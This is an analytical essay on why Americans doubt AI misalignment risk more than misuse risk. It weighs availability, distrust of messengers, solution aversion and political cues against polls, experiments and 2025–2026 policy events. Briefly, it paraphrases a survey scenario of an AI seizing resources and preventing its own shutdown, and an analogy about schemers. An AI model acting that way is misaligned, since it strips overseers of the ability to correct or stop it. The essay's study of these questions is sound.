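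Voters thought existential risks more likely than the experts did, which fits poorly with the view that people doubt misalignment because they can't follow the steps. The experts had published at leading machine-learning conferences and presumably found it easier than voters to picture how training goes wrong. Knowing how AI systems work may make some disasters easier to imagine and others easier to dismiss. The experts may also have been atypical, since only 120 of the 8,000 people the researchers emailed replied.

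The voter sample was also small, about as informative as a simple random sample of 140 people after removing inattentive respondents and allowing for the weighting. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked voters for their party but used the answers only to make the sample more representative. Their anonymised data are public, so someone could check whether Democrats and Republicans differed more over existential risks than over misuse, though a sample this small would reveal only a very large difference.

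### Whether a fuller picture changes minds

If people doubt a danger because they can't picture it, a good description should make them more worried. *Study Report*, Travis M.'s longer account of the Clearer Thinking survey, describes a relevant experiment. The survey randomly gave 200 people a one-sentence definition of each of the 16 concerns and gave another 203 the same definitions followed by a longer description with examples. The description of superintelligence explained how a system told to make as much money as possible might seize the planet's resources and stop anyone from switching it off.

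The longer descriptions raised average concern by only 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 4, which could easily be chance. This is limited evidence against the view, because the figure is an average over all 16 concerns. If the longer descriptions had raised concern about superintelligence by half a point and changed nothing else, the average would have risen by 0.03. Participants may also have needed little help to imagine scams and job losses. A more useful test would compare the increase for superintelligence with the increase for scams.

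Wilson, an advocate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a much larger effect. In a pilot study, 52% of participants became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI after reading a three-minute article on superintelligence. The article used Cotra's analogy of a child who inherits a huge company and must hire an adult to run it, but can't reliably tell honest applicants from schemers.

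The Clearer Thinking result deserves more weight because it compares randomly assigned groups. When people who have just read a warning are asked how much it changed their minds, they may exaggerate to be agreeable. But Cotra's analogy, unlike the Clearer Thinking description, replaces the machine with a dishonest human applicant, and it may work better for that reason. An experiment could test this by comparing the analogy with an equally long explanation that has no people in it.

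### Which messages move people to act

The message test mentioned at the start, run in October 2025 with 1,063 Americans, also seems to support this view. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

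Their method, maximum difference scaling, has people choose between messages instead of rating each one separately. Each respondent saw 15 screens with four randomly chosen messages and picked the best and worst message on each. A typical respondent saw every message about three times, and the whole sample saw each one roughly 3,500 times. In the simplest scoring, a message gains a point each time someone picks it as best and loses one each time someone picks it as worst. A score of zero means people picked it as best and worst equally often.

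This avoids a common problem with ratings, where many people call everything important. But the scores are only relative. Even if all 18 messages would persuade most people to sign a petition, one would still come last.

Jobs and children did best, existential risk did worst, and weapons of mass destruction fell in between. According to the abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it was last or second to last for most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

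The order of the messages fits the idea that people respond to what they can picture, since most adults know someone who has lost a job and many have children. But a message can fail to motivate people who believe it. A father may think extinction is quite possible and still choose the message about children, because he knows what he would ask a politician to do about chatbots for teenagers. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI.

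They are also advocates. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI's risks, and the paper argues for a campaign strategy. That doesn't make the results wrong, and random selection of messages limits how far anyone could bias them. But the team wrote all 18 messages, with only three per theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the result for the whole mental health theme. With three different messages, existential risk might have done better or worse.

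### Fear of death and exponential growth

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why people respond weakly to existential risk. People avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they pay less attention to things unconnected with their own lives. The third reason is close to the availability heuristic. The other two are separate claims, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that fear of death affects how people think about AI.

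Trippenbach and colleagues' own test casts doubt on the idea that reminders of death make people reject a message. If that were so, messages about weapons of mass destruction should have failed too, but they did better than messages about inequality and mental health. Messages about children also did well, even though people in focus groups kept bringing up two teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the success of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected opinion and policy, to many viewers' memories of the Second World War. This is plausible, but it implies that a familiar kind of mass death can hold people's attention.

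Fear of death would also fit poorly into an explanation that leaves out politics. According to the theory that Trippenbach and colleagues rely on, people who are reminded of death cling harder to their existing worldview. Warnings of extinction could then push left and right further apart, as well as lower overall acceptance of the danger.

The argument about growth is better supported in general, because experiments have repeatedly found that people underestimate exponential growth. Suppose an AI system's ability on some measure doubles every six months. After five years it will have doubled ten times, to 1,024 times its starting value. Someone who sees the first doubling and expects the same amount to be added every six months will predict only 11 times the starting value.

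This mistake could make people think that dangerous AI is further off than it is. But it can't easily explain why they doubt misalignment more than misuse, because the same growth would give terrorists more powerful tools. People who corrected the mistake would still not know whether a very capable system would have aims of its own. Researchers could test the claim by giving people a few problems on compound growth and checking whether those who solved them were more likely to accept misalignment as a danger, but no more likely to accept misuse as one.

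### A lower level, but no gap

If misuse is easier to imagine than misalignment, more people should accept misuse as a danger. Responses to Quinnipiac's forced-choice question and the unprompted answers people gave Civiqs both fit this prediction. The view also predicts no difference between left and right, which fits the 2023 polls on extinction but not the partisan gap that has opened since.

The message test gives another reason to doubt that the explanation is purely non-political. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which Trippenbach and colleagues attribute to a concern with security. Harris voters can surely picture a terrorist with a biological weapon as easily as Trump voters can, so the two groups should have responded alike if ease of imagining were all that mattered. The result also counts against the common belief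 that concern about misuse unites people, since this misuse theme appealed more to one side.

Part of the difference could be due to age, because Trump voters are older on average. Part could also come from the scoring. Respondents pick one best and one worst option on each screen, so under simple scoring every group's scores must average zero. If Trump voters scored inequality 20 points lower than Harris voters did, their scores for the other five themes would have to be 4 points higher on average, even if they were no more worried about weapons. It is quite possible that Trump voters did score inequality lower, since conservatives in the Clearer Thinking survey were less concerned about it.

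Someone who holds this view could reply that people on the left and right think of different examples because they follow different news. Someone who often hears about terrorism will find an AI-assisted attack easier to imagine than someone who hears mostly about billionaires. That could explain a gap between left and right, but the explanation would then depend on politics as well as on what is easy to imagine.

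## The view that people distrust the messenger

On this view, many people doubt that misalignment is a danger because they distrust the executives and researchers who warn about it. People on the left and right could find a rogue AI system equally easy to picture and still disagree about whether to fear one, because they trust different people on the subject.

### Taking someone's word for it

Most people know why a terrorist would want a weapon and what terrorists do with one, so they can judge that danger for themselves. Hardly anyone outside the field can judge whether training might leave an AI system with hidden aims, so people must largely take the word of specialists, many of whom run AI companies or have worked for them. In July 2026, for example, more than 1,100 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if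 needed (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026).

Distrust of the messenger can weaken warnings about misuse, but to a lesser degree. Whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a pathogen is also a technical question, and AI companies are among those who warn about it. But the police, the army and public health officials, who don't sell chatbots, can speak about biological weapons too.

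Distrusting an interested party can be reasonable. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that misalignment is a serious danger, and then an AI executive warns about it. The listener believes executives are 90% likely to give this warning if the danger is real, but 60% likely to give it even if it isn't, because it makes their product sound powerful. By Bayes' rule, the warning should raise the listener's estimate from 20% to only about 27%. If the warning came from someone who was also 90% likely to give it if the danger is real, but only 10% likely to give it otherwise, it should raise the estimate to about 69%.

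In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of adults said they had little or no trust in AI leaders. On this view, such distrust lowers belief in misalignment, but it explains a gap between left and right only if one side distrusts the messengers more than the other does.

### The same warning to conservatives and liberals

Some evidence that conservatives distrust the messenger comes from focus groups that Engagious ran on 28 and 29 July 2026 and again on 13 and 20 August. The participants were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these dial tests, they turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions from moment to moment.

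The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Musk founded the AI company xAI, Altman runs OpenAI and Amodei runs Anthropic. The idea was that people who sell a technology must have a good reason to call it dangerous. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

For the August groups, Engagious replaced the three names with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Dangers that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to both conservatives and liberals.

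The July result fits the view that conservatives distrust AI executives. The August result does too, because participants could judge the incident without caring what Altman thought of it. But the August result fits equally well with the view that misuse is easier to imagine. The new script gave people the believable example of misalignment that they had lacked, and they began to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. Because Engagious removed the executives and added the incident at the same time, nobody can tell which change produced the August result.

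For the August script, Engagious also added an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, and replaced an unpopular claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. It didn't randomly assign participants to the scripts, and two weeks of news about AI separated the rounds. Engagious doesn't give the size of the groups or say who paid for them. Focus groups are usually small, so a handful of unusually sceptical conservatives in July could have produced the contrast with liberals.

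It is also unclear why the executives failed to persuade conservatives. Party loyalty alone doesn't explain this well, because Musk was among the Silicon Valley billionaires who supported Trump as he came into office, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026). Conservatives may have distrusted all three men as technology executives, or their distrust of Altman and Amodei may have outweighed their trust in Musk. Separate scripts, each naming one executive, could have distinguished these possibilities.

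### Scientist or journalist

Researchers have tested the messenger's effect more rigorously on other questions about AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. One group read nothing. The others read a short text about either the energy AI could save in buildings or the electricity AI consumes, and each text cited either a scientist's work or a news article.

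The table shows how much each text changed people's beliefs about AI's effect on the environment, compared with reading nothing. The scale runs from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

| Text | Citing a scientist | Citing the news |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI consumes energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Brodeur and colleagues found that people's responses depended heavily on what the text said and very little on whom it cited. The cited source made a statistically significant difference to only one outcome, people's preference for a fridge with AI in it. The study measured 14 outcomes for two kinds of text, so about one such result would be expected by chance.

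This counts against the idea that people always judge a message by its messenger, but it is a weak test of whether distrust of the messenger explains the dispute over misalignment. The researchers varied the source by changing a few words. A scientist and a reporter differ in expertise, but neither profits when people worry about AI's electricity use, and the texts didn't link either to a political party. If conservatives reject Altman because of his motives or politics, this kind of experiment would not detect it.

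News outlets have political reputations. *AI X-risk in the news*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared people's concern about extinction before and after they saw various media items. Average concern rose by 1.5 points after items from The Economist and CNN, but by only 0.9 after a Fox News article and 0.7 after a Fox News video. The post suggests that reputable outlets may be more persuasive. But the items also differed in content, so the Fox items may have made a weaker case. To test the effect of an outlet's reputation, a researcher would have to show everyone the same article under different logos.

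### Bias against one's own side

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment on economic beliefs that did vary political bias. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with ChatGPT, which tried to change their mind.

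Before the conversation, participants were split into four equal groups. The first saw a blank screen, and the second read that AI systems can be biased in general. The third and fourth read that ChatGPT leaned towards the party they opposed. The fourth also read about Altman's politics and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party. The researchers used real details about Altman for both parties. They told Republicans that he had once compared Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden. They told Democrats that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund.

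Among participants who read no warning, agreement with their original view fell by 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 among those who read only that ChatGPT favored the other party, and by 0.86 among those who also read about Altman. The longer warning therefore made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive, with a margin of error of 12 points, and cut the share of people who gave up their view completely from 34% to 22%.

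The general warning about bias had no detectable effect. People evidently cared more that the chatbot might be biased toward the other side than that it might be unreliable. The warnings about the other party had a similar effect on Democrats and Republicans, so this distrust isn't limited to conservatives. But Republicans who had received no warning were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against them. If conservatives extend that suspicion to the people who run AI companies, it could help explain the July focus groups.

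DiGiuseppe and Robison also found that participants who read the longer warning wrote more and argued back more. The researchers had considered that participants might instead stop paying attention to a messenger they distrusted. An advocate who sends a distrusted spokesperson may therefore prompt an audience to think up objections.

Even so, ChatGPT kept about 72% of its persuasive power after people had read the harshest criticism of it. If human messengers are similar, distrust would weaken warnings about misalignment without making them useless. That comparison is very uncertain, because people may react differently to an executive, and because most participants could check what ChatGPT told them against some experience of rent, taxes or jobs. People hearing about misalignment have much less to check it against, so the messenger could matter more.

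### Trust in scientists

Americans are divided by party over scientists too, so scientists may not be a safer choice of messenger than executives. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Public Engagement with Scientists* (Mackey, Villanueva and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison report, describes a survey of 7,066 adults conducted in September and October 2025. In it, 68% of Democrats, 43% of independents and 35% of Republicans agreed that scientists act in the best interests of the public. The 33-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is about twice as wide as the party gaps over human extinction from AI.

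Pew Research Center (2026) says the partisan gap in trust in scientists is far wider than it was before the COVID-19 pandemic. *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States* (Schulman, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) reports that fifty years ago Republicans trusted scientists more than Democrats did.

When Wisconsin researchers surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025, 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans thought AI would be very or extremely risky for society (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*). If people's beliefs about AI depended heavily on trust in scientists, Republicans should have been much less worried than Democrats. People who distrust science were, if anything, slightly more worried about AI. Of those who thought science should have the least authority, 53% saw AI as that risky, compared with 48% of those who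 thought it should have the most.

The history also counts against this view. In Pew's surveys, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats until 2025, even though they had trusted scientists less for years. Distrust of scientists can hardly be the main reason the parties differ over AI, since it would have made Republicans the less worried party.

But these surveys asked about AI in general. A Republican can worry about a child's homework or a cousin's job without hearing from a scientist, and may still ignore scientists who warn that people could lose control of AI. Distrust of scientists in general also may not extend to AI researchers. A person who thinks that public health officials mishandled the pandemic might listen to an engineer who built the AI system in question. Researchers would need to ask people separately whether they trust AI researchers and whether they believe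 people could lose control of AI.

### The dispute over a slowdown

The messengers became a political issue in September 2026. Amodei published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown so that safety research could catch up. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles* reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported it. Amodei also promised to let outside evaluators into Anthropic and asked for an antitrust exemption so that rivals could cooperate on safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

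Trump responded on 13 September, during a trip to Ireland. He conceded that guardrails were possible but blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". He was dismissing both the danger and the people warning of it. His remark was an elite cue, a signal from a prominent figure to people about what their side believes.

David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, questioned the executives' sincerity. He asked why the companies needed the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*).

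Sacks's question has some merit. A warning is more believable when the speaker gives something up by making it, and a company that really feared its next model could refuse to build it. The usual answer is that a company that stops alone lets a less careful rival take the lead, which is why Amodei wanted permission to coordinate. That answer is coherent, but the public is still hearing the warning from companies that have so far given up little. Opening Anthropic to outside evaluators is a real concession, though a much smaller one than pausing.

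### Two ways to distrust a company

Critics on the left have been suspicious as well. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public while its head called for a slowdown. Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026), in the left-leaning *New Republic*, calls Trump foolish for opposing regulation but says that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design it. On the right, The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) accuses the companies of using safety as an excuse to form a cartel. Regulatory capture is when an industry turns to its own advantage the rules meant to restrain it.

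These critics agree that the companies are self-interested, but they can still disagree about whether the danger is real. Those who think the executives are exaggerating it to get favorable rules have a reason to doubt it, while those who think the executives are taking reckless risks for money have a reason to believe in it, since greedy people are more likely to release a system they can't control. Trump and his allies have mostly dismissed the concerns as overblown or self-serving, as Garekar reported in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026).

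General distrust of AI companies can't by itself explain why people doubt misalignment, because some distrustful people think the companies exaggerate AI's dangers and others think they understate them. Distrust would explain the doubt only if people suspected exaggeration. A poll that measured only trust wouldn't separate the two groups, but a survey could ask whether AI executives overstate, understate or accurately describe the dangers of their products. If conservatives more often answered "overstate" and liberals "understate", distrust of the same people could produce a gap between left and right on misalignment.

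Anthropic also has a partisan image, which may encourage such a difference. A February opinion piece in RealClearPolicy, *The AI Arms Race* (2026), names former Biden officials among Anthropic's leaders and quotes a former Trump official who called the company a "safe haven" for them. This charge resembles the accusation that made ChatGPT less persuasive in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. Axios (2026) reports that Anthropic also angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons.

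### Leaders and the party reversal

If people take their views of AI from political leaders, their opinions could change much faster than their values. Rutgers found that the parties swapped places on confidence in AI in under two years, and few people could have changed their whole outlook on society in that time.

Trump's own position on AI changed before Republicans warmed to it more than Democrats did. Smith (2025) notes in *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* that Trump barely mentioned AI during the 2024 campaign and said in one interview that "we have to be very careful with it". The day after his inauguration in January 2025, he stood beside Altman to announce a $500 billion investment. In a poll that Axios published in May 2026, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year. Axios suggests that Trump's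 enthusiasm may have reassured his supporters.

Democratic leaders have moved the other way, though mostly later. 凤凰网's *特朗普拒绝AI巨头放缓呼吁 称保持美国领先地位* (2026), a Chinese article drawing on the *Washington Post*, reports that Barack Obama privately urged Democratic leaders to put AI regulation at the centre of their agenda. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* (2026) reports that Obama and Kamala Harris both called for public oversight after the executives' appeal.

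*What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a study of Germany and the United States, found the same kind of match between leaders and voters. Compared with other voters, supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more in favor of moderating AI output, for example to make it safer or less biased. The paper presents this as a sign that people follow their leaders. But leaders also follow voters, and both may share the same values.

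Timing can help to tell these apart. Borwein and colleagues found party differences in beliefs about AI's economic effects in November 2023, before Trump had said much about the subject, so the differences probably came from older disagreements about business and work. Dolan reports that the researchers expected politicians to exploit such divisions, in which case leaders would be widening an existing gap.

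The theory explains fear of extinction less well than it explains confidence in AI. If Trump's dismissals had persuaded his supporters, conservatives should have become less afraid. Yet in YouGov's polls conservatives were about as worried about AI ending humanity in 2026 as in 2023, and only liberals had become more worried. Trump may have influenced his opponents more than his supporters, if liberals grew suspicious of AI because he embraced it. Or he may have kept conservatives from becoming more worried. We can't tell from polls whether he had either effect or whether people were simply reacting to the growing power of AI systems.

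The reversal in confidence could also have causes other than cues. People may trust AI more when their own party oversees it, whatever its leaders say. Some voters who like technology may also have become Republicans, which would change the parties' averages without changing anyone's mind about AI. Researchers could rule out this second explanation by interviewing the same people repeatedly and grouping them by their original party. They could then identify the effect of cues by comparing Republicans who follow politics closely with those who don't. Both groups know who is president, but the first is far more likely to have heard what he thinks about AI.

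Republicans also hear conflicting views from prominent figures in their party. The president has called warnings of extinction from AI a hoax, while Senator Hawley is alarmed about rogue AI. This disagreement may be why so many Republicans still fear extinction from AI. Fortune reported in May that AI regulation splits Trump's base, and that most Republicans feared AI's effects on jobs and children.

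The speed of the reversal is evidence against the idea that fixed worldviews determine what people think of AI. It is weaker evidence against Kahan's full theory, in which people learn what a danger means to their group partly from figures they trust. In the HPV vaccine experiment, changing which expert made which argument nearly removed the gap between people with different worldviews. The two accounts differ over how freely leaders can shape their followers' views. If values limit which cues people accept, Trump could not easily have made Republicans fear AI, but if cues are decisive, he could have done so by repeating in office what he said in 2024.

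### Varying who endorses the warning

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied which party's politicians endorse a warning about misalignment. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), a survey of almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, comes closest. It asked each respondent about a candidate who was randomly assigned a party, Democratic or Republican, and one of three positions, such as making AI companies liable for harms to children. Both Trump voters and Harris voters were more likely to support their own party's candidate if the candidate favored that liability.

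Toscano and Stone tested whether a candidate's position on AI changes what voters think of the candidate. They did not test for a cue, in which the candidate changes what voters think of AI. Their result still suggests that politicians in both parties could criticise AI companies without losing their own voters, at least on issues involving children.

In another part of the survey, Toscano and Stone showed people statements about AI by five public figures, without saying whose they were. The most popular, with 60% agreement, was from Pope Leo XIV, who asked the builders of AI to "cultivate moral discernment". Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man got 44%, and a hopeful statement by Altman about scientific progress got 38%. Because respondents didn't see the names, these results don't measure how the messenger affects agreement. The researchers could have measured that by showing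 the names to half of the respondents and comparing the two halves.

The same survey gives some indication of how people judge the two dangers when no messenger is involved. Seventy percent of voters would hold an AI company liable if its system gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69% would if a system went rogue and shut down a power plant. But the question was about liability after a disaster, so people could answer it without thinking either disaster was likely.

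To test this view properly, researchers could show participants the same short warning about misalignment, attributed at random to Hawley, Sanders, an AI executive or nobody. Other participants would read a warning about misuse with the same four attributions. Hawley and Sanders have both expressed alarm about AI, so researchers might find real statements close enough to use. To detect a messenger effect on Republicans that is 10 points larger for misalignment than for misuse, they would need roughly 800 Republicans for each combination of danger and messenger. Studying Democrats as well would require the same number of them.

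Distrust of the usual messengers would be a good explanation for why misalignment is more disputed if Hawley's name raised Republicans' belief in misalignment much more than their belief in misuse. If his name raised both equally, that would show only that Republicans are more receptive to a Republican, and something else would have to explain the difference between the two dangers.

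## The view that people object to the remedy

The last of the four views is that people doubt misalignment more than misuse because taking misalignment seriously seems to commit them to slowing AI down or regulating it heavily, and they don't want to do either. A Republican voter who trusts Hawley completely might still balk at a treaty that binds American AI companies, and on this view that reluctance affects what the voter believes about the danger.

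### Experiments on climate change and crime

Campbell and Kay, researchers at Duke University, named this pattern solution aversion. Their paper *Solution Aversion* (2014) reports four studies of it, three on the environment and one on crime.

In the climate experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, and then evaluated a policy to address the warming. Some read about a carbon tax or another form of government regulation, while others read about a free-market approach, such as new green technology. According to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don’t Like the Solutions* (2014), 22% of Republicans who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said, compared with 55% of those who read about the free market. The policy made no difference to what Democrats believed.

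In the crime experiment, liberals played down the problem. Participants read about violent home break-ins, with either looser or tighter gun laws proposed as the remedy. When the remedy was looser laws, people who favoured gun control were more likely to say that break-ins were rare. So the tendency isn't limited to conservatives, and if the view is right, liberals should also doubt an AI danger when they dislike its remedy. A fair test would be a warning about terrorists that calls for the police to read everyone's chatbot conversations.

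These experiments were small, with 120 to 188 participants each. Even if half of the 188 had been Republicans, split evenly between the two policies, the 33-point difference would have a margin of error of about 19 points. The climate question also measured something narrower than denial, since a Republican who expected two degrees of warming counted as doubting the forecast.

Effects outside the laboratory are probably much smaller. Climate Advocacy Lab summarises two reviews of research on climate messages and reports that, on average, one person changes their mind for every 43 who see a message. It thinks, though, that free-market policies may be among the better ways to persuade conservatives. In Kahan's much larger geoengineering experiment, the remedy didn't significantly change how much people disagreed about how serious climate change is.

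Some of the effect may also come from distrust of the writer, since Republicans who saw the forecast next to a carbon tax could have guessed that a liberal wrote it. *Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) compared how credible readers found a scientist when an op-ed only gave information and when it also argued for a controversial solution. In the corrected figures (2019), arguing for the solution lowered the scientist's credibility by 0.38 points on flu, raised it by 0.26 on severe weather, and made no detectable difference on marijuana or climate change. Evidently, proposing a controversial remedy doesn't always discredit the person who does it. But these are averages over all readers, and a remedy that put off conservatives and pleased liberals could leave the average unchanged.

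Without an experiment, it is very hard to tell whether opposing a remedy makes people doubt the problem or the reverse. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that Republicans who believed more strongly in climate change were much more supportive of a policy against it, but acknowledged that opposition to the policy could be reducing belief. A poll showing that opponents of AI regulation are less afraid of AI would be just as ambiguous.

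### The remedies compared

To apply the view to AI, one has to ask what people think they would be agreeing to if they accepted each danger.

| Danger | Common remedy | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Prosecuting people who use AI for crime | Criminals |
| Misuse | Screening orders for synthetic DNA | DNA suppliers and laboratories |
| Misuse | Stronger cyber defence | Government agencies and operators of power grids, banks and the like |
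| Misuse | Controls on exports of AI chips | Chipmakers and their foreign customers |
| Misalignment | Slowing or pausing development | AI companies and their investors |
| Misalignment | Binding safety rules | AI companies |
| Misalignment | International agreements | Every country that signs, including the United States |

The remedies for misuse mostly extend what governments already do. Police forces and armies exist to deal with people who mean harm. Screening DNA orders for parts of dangerous pathogens is similar to the checks that sellers of explosives carry out. Export controls are meant to keep powerful chips away from rivals such as China, so they appeal to people who want to win the AI race.

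The remedies for misalignment conflict with leaving markets alone and staying ahead of China, two aims that are especially common on the American right. A pause in AI development would interfere with the market and, unless China paused too, would reduce the American lead. An agreement with China would require trusting its government or inspecting its data centres.

But neither danger is tied to one kind of remedy. A government could respond to misalignment by paying for research, which would cost companies nothing. It could respond to misuse by banning the release of models that anyone can download and modify, which would ruin some companies' business. Testing new models before release helps against both dangers.

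Researchers could therefore test the danger and the remedy separately by warning some Republicans about misuse and others about misalignment, and in each case proposing either binding limits on companies or publicly funded research. If Republicans are objecting to the remedy, they should doubt both dangers more when they read about binding limits, and they should find misalignment no less believable than misuse when the remedy is the same. With about 150 Republicans in each of the four groups, researchers could detect an effect of the remedy half as large as the one Campbell and Kay found.

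Such an experiment would have to measure belief in the danger separately from support for the remedy, because people can reject a remedy without doubting the danger. Suppose an official thinks there is a 6% chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI and that a slowdown would halve it. The official also thinks the slowdown would make Chinese dominance 20 percentage points more likely, and considers that outcome a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. Measured in percentage points of catastrophe risk, the slowdown prevents 3 and adds the equivalent of 5, so the official opposes it while still believing the risk is 6%. This would be solution aversion only if dislike of the slowdown led the official to lower that estimate, say to 1%.

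### Two institutes change their names

Governments have to choose remedies as well as form opinions, so their actions are another kind of evidence. In 2025 the British and American governments each removed "safety" from the name of their public institute for testing advanced AI models.

Britain moved first, when Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government, announced on 14 February that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gave only misuse as examples of serious risks: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would also get a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Its stated goal at its launch in November 2023 had been broader, as eWeek's *UK Renames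 AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* pointed out. That goal covered risks ranging from social harms such as bias to the extreme case of humanity losing control of AI completely.

However, the government remained concerned about loss of control. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and the only subjects he explicitly ruled out were bias and freedom of speech. Ten days later, he warned in a written statement (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025) that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious actors. He said Britain could not afford to ignore these risks and that the institute would be critical to dealing with them.

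British ministers put misuse first in public while still accepting misalignment as a danger. This is weak evidence for solution aversion, because a centre-left government has no strong objection to regulation. Ministers may also have had a simpler reason to talk about security, since they were promising economic growth and announcing a partnership with Anthropic on the same day.

The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical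 weapons". It would also resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

Lutnick didn't mention loss of control in his statement. His closest reference was a promise to look for "covert, malicious behavior" in AI systems, but only those made by America's adversaries. Hidden behavior in AI was thus an acceptable subject as long as a foreign government was to blame and the remedy was to inspect foreign products.

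Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) saw the institute turning from reducing long-term risks to pursuing speed and competition. MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission. Both could be right, because CAISI kept testing models but lost much of its public justification for testing them for misalignment.

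### Biosecurity, evaluation and the race with China

A month later, the Trump administration set out its wider policy in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). The White House opened the plan by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI and comparing it to the space race. Two of the seven items in the plan's international and security section are biosecurity and evaluating frontier models, the most capable ones, for national security risks. They appear alongside stricter export controls and a promise to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

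The plan would require institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. CAISI would also lead tests of frontier models in partnership with their developers, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*. Even the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* that it is appropriate for the federal government to stay at the forefront of evaluating national risks from these models.

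The plan also supports research that matters to people worried about misalignment. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists interpretability, or research into why a model behaves as it does, among the plan's priorities. The administration also wanted more research on controlling AI systems because, it said, the armed forces can't easily rely on a system whose behaviour nobody can predict. That concern is very different from fear of an AI takeover, but much of the research would be the same.

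This fits the view quite well, because the administration rejected regulation and international oversight but would fund work on misalignment when the remedy was research that would make American AI more useful. It fits almost as well with the explanation that the administration never thought much about loss of control and just wanted reliable weapons.

### The order that Trump didn't sign

In 2026 the administration moved cautiously towards oversight. In May, CAISI made voluntary agreements with several leading developers to examine their new models before release, according to EY. Trump was due to sign an executive order on 21 May that asked companies for 90 days of early access to their most advanced models. The lobbying firm BGR Group wrote in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that he refused a few hours before the signing, reportedly after David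 Sacks raised concerns. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026).

On 2 June Trump signed a milder version of the order. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) attributes the change to industry complaints of overregulation, and says companies would now be asked for only a month of access. They could still decline, and Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* notes that new models would need no licence or other government approval.

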